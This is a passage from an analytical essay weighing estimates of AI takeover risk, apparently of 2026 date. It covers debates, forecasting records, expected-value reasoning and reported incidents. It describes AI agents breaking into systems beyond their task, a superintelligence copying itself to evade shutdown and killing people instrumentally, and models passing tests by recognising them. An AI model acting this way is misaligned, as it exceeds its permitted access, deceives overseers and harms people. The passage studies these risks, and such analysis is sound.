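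Alexander's reply in October, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), begins with that claim about intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, he writes, and he needs to assume only that later models will continue the trend until they surpass people. He cites studies which found that animals good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and says the same is true of successive AI models. He also cites Pinker's 2022 guess that larger models would not fix failures such as GPT-3's inability to reliably add one trophy to two. GPT-4 fixed that failure, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

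Alexander is right about the record, which is a good reason to distrust Pinker's predictions of what AI will be unable to do. But the abilities machines now have are not evidence about what they will want, so Pinker could be wrong about every one of those predictions and still be right that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

Pinker (2026) replied at length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the bleaker ending of *AI 2027* as an example of how far-fetched such forecasts are. In that ending, a superintelligence waits until people trust it, ends most disease and poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. However, in the passage he quotes, it kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels, not out of a lust for domination. Pinker's argument about alpha males therefore does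 not apply to this story, which depends on instrumental convergence.

Alexander and Pinker agree on more than they seem to. Pinker's claim that being clever is different from wanting something is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligence would not automatically be kind or cruel. The two still need to settle whether the goals developers give to AI systems will restrain the pursuit of useful means, as Thorstad's respect for the law stops him from robbing banks. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, both men also consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Alexander puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at roughly one in four, while Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

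### Chances to intervene

Other sceptics rely more on how people will respond than on what goals AI systems will have. They argue that a machine can't take over the world without warning, because people would first have to build it, supply it and give it access to important systems, and could change their minds at every stage. They also argue that failures along the way would frighten people into acting.

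*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the claim that people would have chances to stop a dangerous AI the argument from checkpoints for intervention. Pinker's response to the danger of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that until somebody had automated the entire economy, a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. It would therefore want to keep people alive, and they would have many years to reconsider. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice that computers were trying to kill them and turn the computers off.

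Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after somebody builds a superintelligence. They have little faith in the later ones, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. This is a fair reply to Schmidt if the system is already superintelligent, but it is less convincing for the period before that, when systems might be capable enough to misbehave and still too weak to get away with it. The later checkpoints are most useful during that period.

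They consider it more promising not to build a dangerous system in the first place, but people would have to recognise that the system would be dangerous and then agree not to build it. Recognising the danger is hard because new abilities have often surprised developers, who still understand little of what happens inside their models. Agreement is hard because a company that stops may lose its market to one that doesn't. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and none did. The following year the governor of California vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might hinder innovation.

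Several checkpoints help a great deal only if they do not all fail for the same reason. A common cause would make them much more likely to all fail together, as with the premises in the earlier example of two worlds. Commercial competition, for instance, could weaken every checkpoint at once.

Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular arguments, neither of which gives much support to a low estimate. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They find little evidence of this, and even if true, it would not make takeover less likely. The other is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses such as greed and carelessness, so people should work on those instead. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing these weaknesses would prevent many harms. But the claim becomes trivial if every technological disaster counts as a result of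 human weakness, and people might have to study takeover scenarios to learn which weaknesses matter most.

### The incidents of 2026

Both sides could only guess how AI systems and people would behave when something went wrong until July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that gave them real cases to examine. Another incident became public in September. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, describes how an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. He concludes that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

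The incidents are security failures, but this does not settle what they show about motive. An agent that enters someone else's computer because the access helps with its task is doing on a small scale what instrumental convergence predicts, but it is not showing anything like catastrophic goal pursuit. In June, Thorstad wrote that no known case of a misgeneralised goal came close to the degree of failure a takeover would require. A break-in that ends when the task does would not refute that claim.

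The incidents are stronger evidence against his argument from moral understanding, because understanding the rules does not guarantee that a system will follow them while it is working. A model that can explain why giving everyone tumours is wrong can presumably also explain why people shouldn't break into computers. Some of the agents broke into computers anyway, though people had disabled some of their safeguards.

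Good behaviour in tests gives only weak support to a low estimate of takeover risk if AI systems can recognise the tests, however many they pass. Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new system has dangerous goals, and a safe system would pass a test 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 2 percent. But if a dangerous system can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it might pass 90 percent of the time, and a pass then lowers the probability only to 9.5 percent.

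The incidents also tested the claim that warnings prompt action. People did notice, and the companies themselves disclosed the July break-ins. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that by October, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving increasingly dire warnings and suggesting that developers coordinate to slow AI progress. Many commentators were suspicious. Some thought the companies were advertising how powerful their products were, and others thought they wanted rules that would shut out smaller rivals.

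Alexander replies that researchers with no stake in these companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

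This response is stronger than the one to the 2023 open letter, because some of the leading developers are now asking for restraint. But asking for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. In October, three months after the disclosures, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The argument from warnings holds only if people become alarmed and agree on a remedy before systems become too capable to stop.

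The break-ins only partly match the demonstrations of danger that sceptical forecasters said in 2023 would change their minds, and prominent sceptics outside that study have not changed theirs. In his September rebuttal of Coxon, Marcus complained that constant attention to fantasies about the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Jerry Kaplan discussed the rogue agents with Lehmann (2026) in October, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and still thought the pessimists were mistaken. Pinker had not changed his mind by late November. Schmidt did change his, but in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues note that he had come to fear malicious people using AI rather than a superintelligence acting on its own.

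A sceptic who learns of the break-ins can reasonably keep a low estimate of the probability of takeover, but the estimate should change. Suppose someone put the probability at 0.5 percent before July, and thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that is not. Their estimate should now be about 1 percent. It should stay at 0.5 percent only if they think the incidents are equally likely in both worlds.

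## How far such low estimates can be trusted

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and prices, most of which had answers within a year or two. Their low estimates of AI risk deserve extra weight only if the same skill extends to questions about AI, to events decades away and to very small probabilities. So far, researchers have been able to test it reasonably well only on questions about AI.

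### The record on AI

The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. Four of those concerned well-known tests of AI: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

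| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters more so. The unexpected speed at which language models improved explains all four outcomes, so the ratios in the four rows can't be multiplied as if the outcomes were independent, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Together, the outcomes favour the experts by little more than a single row does, and the ratio in a single row is between two and four.

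Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green technology, so superforecasters do not underrate every technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming no change works well for such questions, but it cannot identify the rare event that does happen.

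The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. Among the tournament's participants, it found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates of risk, so neither sceptics nor worried people can claim that the better forecasters agreed with them. However, members of the public with better short-run records tended to give lower estimates of risk.

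AI has continued to progress faster than most forecasts predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, which its AI agents had found.

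Todd, a writer who argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, still underestimated AI progress. Todd expected the best models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September. Todd blames this partly on reading test scores on the wrong scale. For example, if a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in a year, someone who expects it to gain two points every year will predict 10 percent three years later. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 32 percent.

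Some forecasters have shortened their timelines. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* in Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he shortened that estimate, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

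### What the record says about takeover

Underrating AI's progress is a mistake about timing, and a low estimate of the probability of takeover may not depend much on timing. The superforecasters, for example, kept most of their confidence when the tournament's organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

Forecasters have so far been poor at predicting what AI systems can do, but they have been right about how slowly the economy responds, which matters to the sceptical case. As Todd notes, most of them expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none.

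But the mistakes about progress could have the same cause as the confidence about control. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration assumed that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption supports both late dates for powerful AI and the belief that people will have time to notice trouble and deal with it. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than a forecaster expected, they should also reconsider how much time people will have. A sceptic who is confident because they think AI systems won't want power has much less to reconsider.

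More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A yes would count heavily against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but it would not show what AGI would go on to do.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

The tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the largest rewards.

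Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. They would win if they all said zero, so the rules alone don't force anyone to think. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they can match her only by doing it too. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting people known for their effort and accuracy.

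The method also assumes that careful people expect one another to be unbiased. In a simple version of the researchers' model, a forecaster loses points for missing the truth and for missing the group's average, and the loss in each case is the square of the distance. Their best answer is then

f = (αt + πm)/(α + π)

Here t is their own estimate of the truth, m is what they expect the group to say, α is how much they care about the truth and π is how much they care about the prize. If they expect the group to agree with them, t and m are the same and they report what they believe. But if they think the risk is 10 percent, expect the group to say 0.4 percent, and care three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they will report 2.8 percent. The tournament avoided this problem by asking people separately for their own forecast and for their prediction of other people's forecasts,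 but it could then reward only the prediction.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Each person answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for being closest to the actual results. The reciprocal scoring group could win prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win the same money by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored on actual results.

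This is good evidence that the method works when useful information is available. Anyone predicting the price of oil three weeks ahead can look up today's price, so people who check it will make forecasts close to one another and to the truth. Forecasters of AI takeover have no comparable fact to look up. They might instead agree on a number they have all seen, such as the medians published after the 2022 tournament. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, themselves call this kind of measure a "silver standard" and advise caution in using it as a stand-in for real accuracy.

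*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that supports their view, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Worried people have reason to take this seriously, but someone can misjudge what others think and still be right about AI.

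### Very small probabilities

Few people have much practice telling a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan called herself an optimist and suggested about 15 percent. Many sceptics would find even a figure a hundred times smaller alarming.

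The institute found a much larger effect in a survey of the public. The median respondent first gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 5 percent chance of extinction from any cause. The researchers then went back to the same people, showed them the odds of eight or ten unlikely events, and asked them to answer again in the form "one in so many". The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause. Both medians shrank by a factor of more than half a million, although nobody had learned anything about AI.

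The second set of answers isn't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me" rather than any particular probability. The format may also matter. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that people associate percentages with elections and odds of one in a million with lotteries, so they think of a different range of answers with each format.

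An employee of the institute replied that the effect should be weaker on superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, and on experts, who usually have settled views already. This is plausible, but the institute had not tested either group at the time of the interview, and even a much weaker effect would be large. If the change of format moved superforecasters by a factor of only ten, their median for AI extinction would fall from 0.38 to about 0.04 percent. The effect does not support estimates near 20 percent, but it makes it hard to treat 0.38 percent as a precise measurement.

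Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure, which Karger put at around one in 50,000. Researchers can use questions with known answers, like this one, to find out which ways of asking work best. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also suggest having forecasters practice judging probabilities below one percent in simulated worlds.

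### Who takes part

A tournament's median forecast also depends on who joins and who stays for the months it takes. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Its members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest dangers. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might make them more willing to accept arguments about AI catastrophe.

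Other kinds of selection would have the opposite effect. Karger suggests that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. Three superforecasters told the organisers they did not want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. If more people like them had joined, the superforecasters' median might have been lower. It is therefore hard to say which way selection moved either group's answer, and Karger warns that the truth need not lie between the two groups' answers.

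### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think governments have to justify burdensome rules to the people who will bear the burden, and that no current estimate of existential risk from AI can provide that justification. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or a help to private companies.

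They consider three ways to support a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and they think none of the proposed comparisons is evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Counting the harm AI has done so far would not help either because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the figure would probably be very low but would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

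A scientist can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact big enough to threaten civilisation, but they have records of thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. Takeover depends on technical progress and government, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Estimates of its probability therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as feelings dressed up as numbers. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

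A good record can justify trusting someone's judgement even when they can't explain it, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no ordinary record can show skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

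A test could reduce that obstacle by asking only about rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, about three should happen. The chance that none would is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so if none does, the forecaster's estimates are probably too high. A few hundred questions could therefore show that a forecaster tends to give a 1 percent chance to things that almost never happen, but not whether AI takeover is one of those things.

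Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens, but very little penalty for a small probability that is too high, so an unsure forecaster should choose the top of their range.

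These are reasons to doubt high estimates, but the main argument applies equally to low ones. If there are no comparable cases, no theory and no test of skill, nobody can justify 0.01 percent any better than 10 percent. A harsh penalty for underestimating a risk also can't correct anyone until the event happens, so forecasters who put the chance of takeover at one in a million and one in ten will have identical records until then. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a reason to distrust every precise number, and a sceptic who relies on it cannot also claim that the risk is known to be tiny.

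### AI forecasters

Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions. They are also cheap and can answer far more questions than a team of people.

Questions about takeover are unusual in almost every way that could cause AI forecasters trouble. They are usually conditional, asking what would happen if somebody built a certain kind of system. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. About a year later, in November 2026, experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is testing them on a computer game like *Civilization*, because researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

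AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. If AI models learned to forecast from the same history as people, they may make the same mistake about the one technology that broke the pattern. The institute's four AI models gave a 12.3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, well above the superforecasters' 2022 median. The low estimate therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the best short-run forecasters all agree on it, but the models' forecast is not strong evidence for a higher one.

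### Errors in the argument itself

A very low estimate usually rests on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account. They were writing partly about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the risk was minute, but such a calculation gives only the probability of disaster if the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

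P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

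Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though the sums are simple and a life is at stake. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

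For takeover, imagine someone whose argument gives a probability of 0.1 percent. They think there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 10 percent if it were:

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.006

Their overall estimate should be about 0.6 percent, six times what the argument alone gave. The table shows the result for other assumptions, always starting from 0.1 percent:

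| Chance of a flaw | 1% risk if flawed | 10% risk if flawed | 30% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 2.1% | 6.1% |

Most arguments about the future of AI have more than a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory, and the calculations. In an argument that AI takeover is unlikely, the theory might be that intelligence brings little power without the help of a large society, and the model might be a list of steps that a takeover would require. The calculations are the least likely part to be wrong. If the theory has a 95 percent chance of being adequate, the model 90 percent and the calculations 99 percent, the whole argument has about an 85 percent chance of being sound.

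The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument fails. Someone who finds a flaw in the argument has to go back to the estimate they would have had without it. That estimate may still be low, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A flaw in a report that aliens will not invade next year would hardly matter, because the estimate without the report would also be tiny. For AI, a sceptic has to decide what they would think if, say, their doubts about power-seeking turned out to be mistaken.

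A second argument helps if it could be right even when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 percent. If the risk in that case is again 10 percent, the overall estimate falls from 0.6 to about 0.12 percent. Someone who doubts both that AI systems will want power and that they could keep it may therefore reasonably have a very low estimate. But the arguments have to be independent. Confidence that institutions will adopt AI slowly and confidence that governments will react in time may both rest on the assumption that change will be gradual, and if it isn't, both could fail together.

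The correction also lowers very high estimates. If an argument gives a 90 percent chance of takeover, but has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10 percent if the argument were flawed, the overall estimate should be 74 percent. No one should apply the correction twice. A superforecaster who says 0.4 percent may already have allowed for being wrong, but multiplying the probabilities of six premises does not include that allowance.

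### Combining estimates that disagree

Someone without a firm view of their own might try to combine other people's. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's was 20 percent. The simple average of these is about 10 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives a very different answer. Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so 0.12 percent is odds of about 0.0012 and 20 percent is odds of 0.25:

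√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.017

Odds of 0.017 are a probability of about 1.7 percent, so the choice of average changes the estimate by a factor of six without any new information about AI.

The simple average is right for someone who thinks that one of the two groups has the correct probability but has no idea which. That person gives a 50 percent chance to the risk being 20 percent, which alone adds 10 percentage points to the average. The sceptics' confidence therefore barely matters. If they had said one in a billion instead of 0.12 percent, the average would still be 10 percent.

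The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups have much the same evidence and their estimates are distorted versions of one underlying probability. If one group is as likely to be ten times too high as the other is to be ten times too low, the errors cancel when the odds are multiplied. The method also handles new evidence consistently. If both groups learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which is not true of the simple average. Its weakness, as with Freitas-Groff's averages, is that very low answers have a lot of influence. If the sceptics said one in a billion, the combined estimate would fall from 1.7 percent to about 0.0016 percent, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

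Both methods can be wrong if the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose that two people start at 5 percent, and each then learns a different, unrelated fact that lowers their estimate to 1 percent. Someone who knew both facts should go down to about 0.2 percent. Separate evidence could therefore justify a combined estimate lower than any single sceptic's, but these forecasters probably had little of it, because they spent eight weeks reading the same arguments on the same forum.

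Weighting the two groups equally is also a choice. The study's design made them the same size, which doesn't mean that each view was equally likely to be right. With the simple average, the combined estimate falls below 1 percent only if the concerned group gets a weight below about 4.5 percent. With the geometric mean, any weight below about 40 percent is enough. To get a very low estimate by combining these forecasts, a reader therefore has to be almost sure that the concerned group is wrong, or have a reason to use the geometric mean.

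Whether one side deserves that much more weight depends on what it knows. A doctor's opinion about a rash deserves more weight than a neighbour's, because doctors have seen many rashes and learned which ones were serious. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI takeover. When two people with the same evidence and similar ability reach different answers, and neither can point to the other's mistake, each has a reason to become less sure. The members of the two groups hardly became less sure, even though they could state each other's arguments well.

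Deference is easier to justify one question at a time. The people who build AI systems have a better record than superforecasters on how fast those systems will improve, so their dates for powerful AI deserve more weight. They have no special record on how governments respond to a crisis, how wars are won or how quickly hospitals and banks change the way they work. A superforecaster with years of accurate forecasts about governments deserves more weight on how governments would respond. Someone who accepted AI researchers' dates and superforecasters' views on how institutions behave would still have to judge for themselves what a system much more capable than people would try to do.

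## What a small probability implies for action

Someone can be almost sure that their house won't burn down this year and still buy a smoke alarm. The decision depends on how likely a fire is, how bad it would be, what the alarm costs and how much it helps. A person who puts the chance of AI takeover at 0.1 percent has given only the first of these, the likelihood.

### Expected deaths

The expected value of an option is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive. If a takeover has a 0.1 percent chance of happening and would kill all of them, the expected number of deaths is

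0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

A measure that cut the risk by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, would save 800,000 lives in expectation. All of that value comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone. The measure would almost certainly save nobody, because the takeover either wouldn't have happened or would happen anyway.

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on mosquito nets could save a life from malaria. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites this as an example of what else an altruist could do with the money. At that price, saving 800,000 people from malaria would cost $4 billion, so the measure against takeover would be the better buy if it cost less than that.

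The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that a takeover would kill everyone. If only one takeover in ten did, the measure would save 80,000 lives. But people who survived a takeover would still lose control of their future, which is hard to express in lives. If that loss took away a tenth of the value of each survivor's life, the measure's benefit would be equivalent to saving nearly twice as many lives.

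The calculation also assumes that the measure works. Nobody has seen a safety rule prevent a takeover, so the one-tenth figure is a guess. If there is a 50% chance that the rule does nothing, its expected value is halved.

Counting future generations makes the stakes much larger. In a scenario that Nick Bostrom calls conservative, a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives. A 1 in 10,000 chance of saving them all would be worth a trillion lives. With stakes this large, even extremely small probabilities seem to justify great sacrifices, which leads many people to distrust the method.

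### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen discusses a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. You are almost certain the stranger is lying. But if you allow a one in a quadrillion chance that the promise is true, the expected reward is a thousand happy days, which is worth more to most people than a wallet. If you think the chance is even smaller, the stranger can promise more days.

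In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen makes the same point with charities. One charity is certain to save one life, and another has a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so choosing it seems reasonable. But the same reasoning favours a charity with a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, and choosing that one means letting somebody die while almost certainly saving nobody.

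Fanaticism, in philosophy, is the view that however good a guaranteed outcome is, and however tiny a probability, some outcome is so good that the tiny chance of it would be better. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also applies the term to disasters, where the question is whether to make large sacrifices to very slightly reduce the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story about a dying person to show that fanaticism is hard to avoid. God gives the person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 percent of the time, then for one that gives a hundred years at slightly lower odds, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value, so each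 seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

Someone who wants to avoid this ending has to refuse one of the trades, even though it offers a vastly larger reward for a tiny increase in risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A 0.1 percent chance of takeover is very different from the mugger's promise, because people often guard against less likely dangers and the figure of 800,000 lives counts only people alive today. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) complains that calling a risk "nonzero" makes people think of a very small one. He rejects arguments in the style of Pascal's wager and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred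 years at around 10 percent. The comparison with the mugger is fairer when someone gives takeover a one in a trillion chance and still wants to prioritize preventing it above everything else for the sake of 10¹⁶ future people.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

One way to deal with the mugger is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignored. Condorcet, a French mathematician, chose one in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should ignore very small probabilities whatever is at stake. He sets his own threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing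 a fair coin 51 times and getting only tails, but he thinks others may reasonably choose differently.

Most of the low estimates in earlier sections are well above all three thresholds:

| Estimate or threshold | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: takeover by 2070, from Carlsmith's premises | 1 in 200 |
| Superforecasters: extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 260 |
| Sceptics in 2023: extinction or collapse from AI by 2100 | 1 in 830 |
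| Most accurate fifth of superforecasters at predicting others: extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| **Buffon's threshold** | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Condorcet's threshold** | 1 in 144,768 |
| Thorstad: catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1 in 5 million |
| **Monton's threshold** | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Someone who accepts Buffon's threshold and Thorstad's estimate can ignore the risk, but someone who puts it at 0.1 percent can't.

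However, whether a risk is above a threshold depends on how people describe it. The superforecasters' 1 in 260 is above Buffon's threshold, but it covers about 78 years, and the equivalent yearly risk, about 1 in 20,000, is below it. This is one of Kosonen's main objections, according to *Summary*, an outline of her paper on tiny probabilities and the far future. The chance of extinction by asteroid on one particular day in 2055 is negligible, but so is the chance on any other day, and the rule doesn't specify whether to count days or centuries. Buffon's own example has the same problem. A man who ignored a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying every day for a year would have ignored a 3.6 percent chance of dying that year. Pruss (2022) recommends applying this kind of discounting to whole policies rather than single decisions, because small chances add up.

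Beckstead and Thomas point out that if we ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, we sometimes have to ignore all of them. Suppose someone will receive extra happy life, with the length chosen at random between zero and one year. The probability of any exact length is zero, so we would ignore every possible result.

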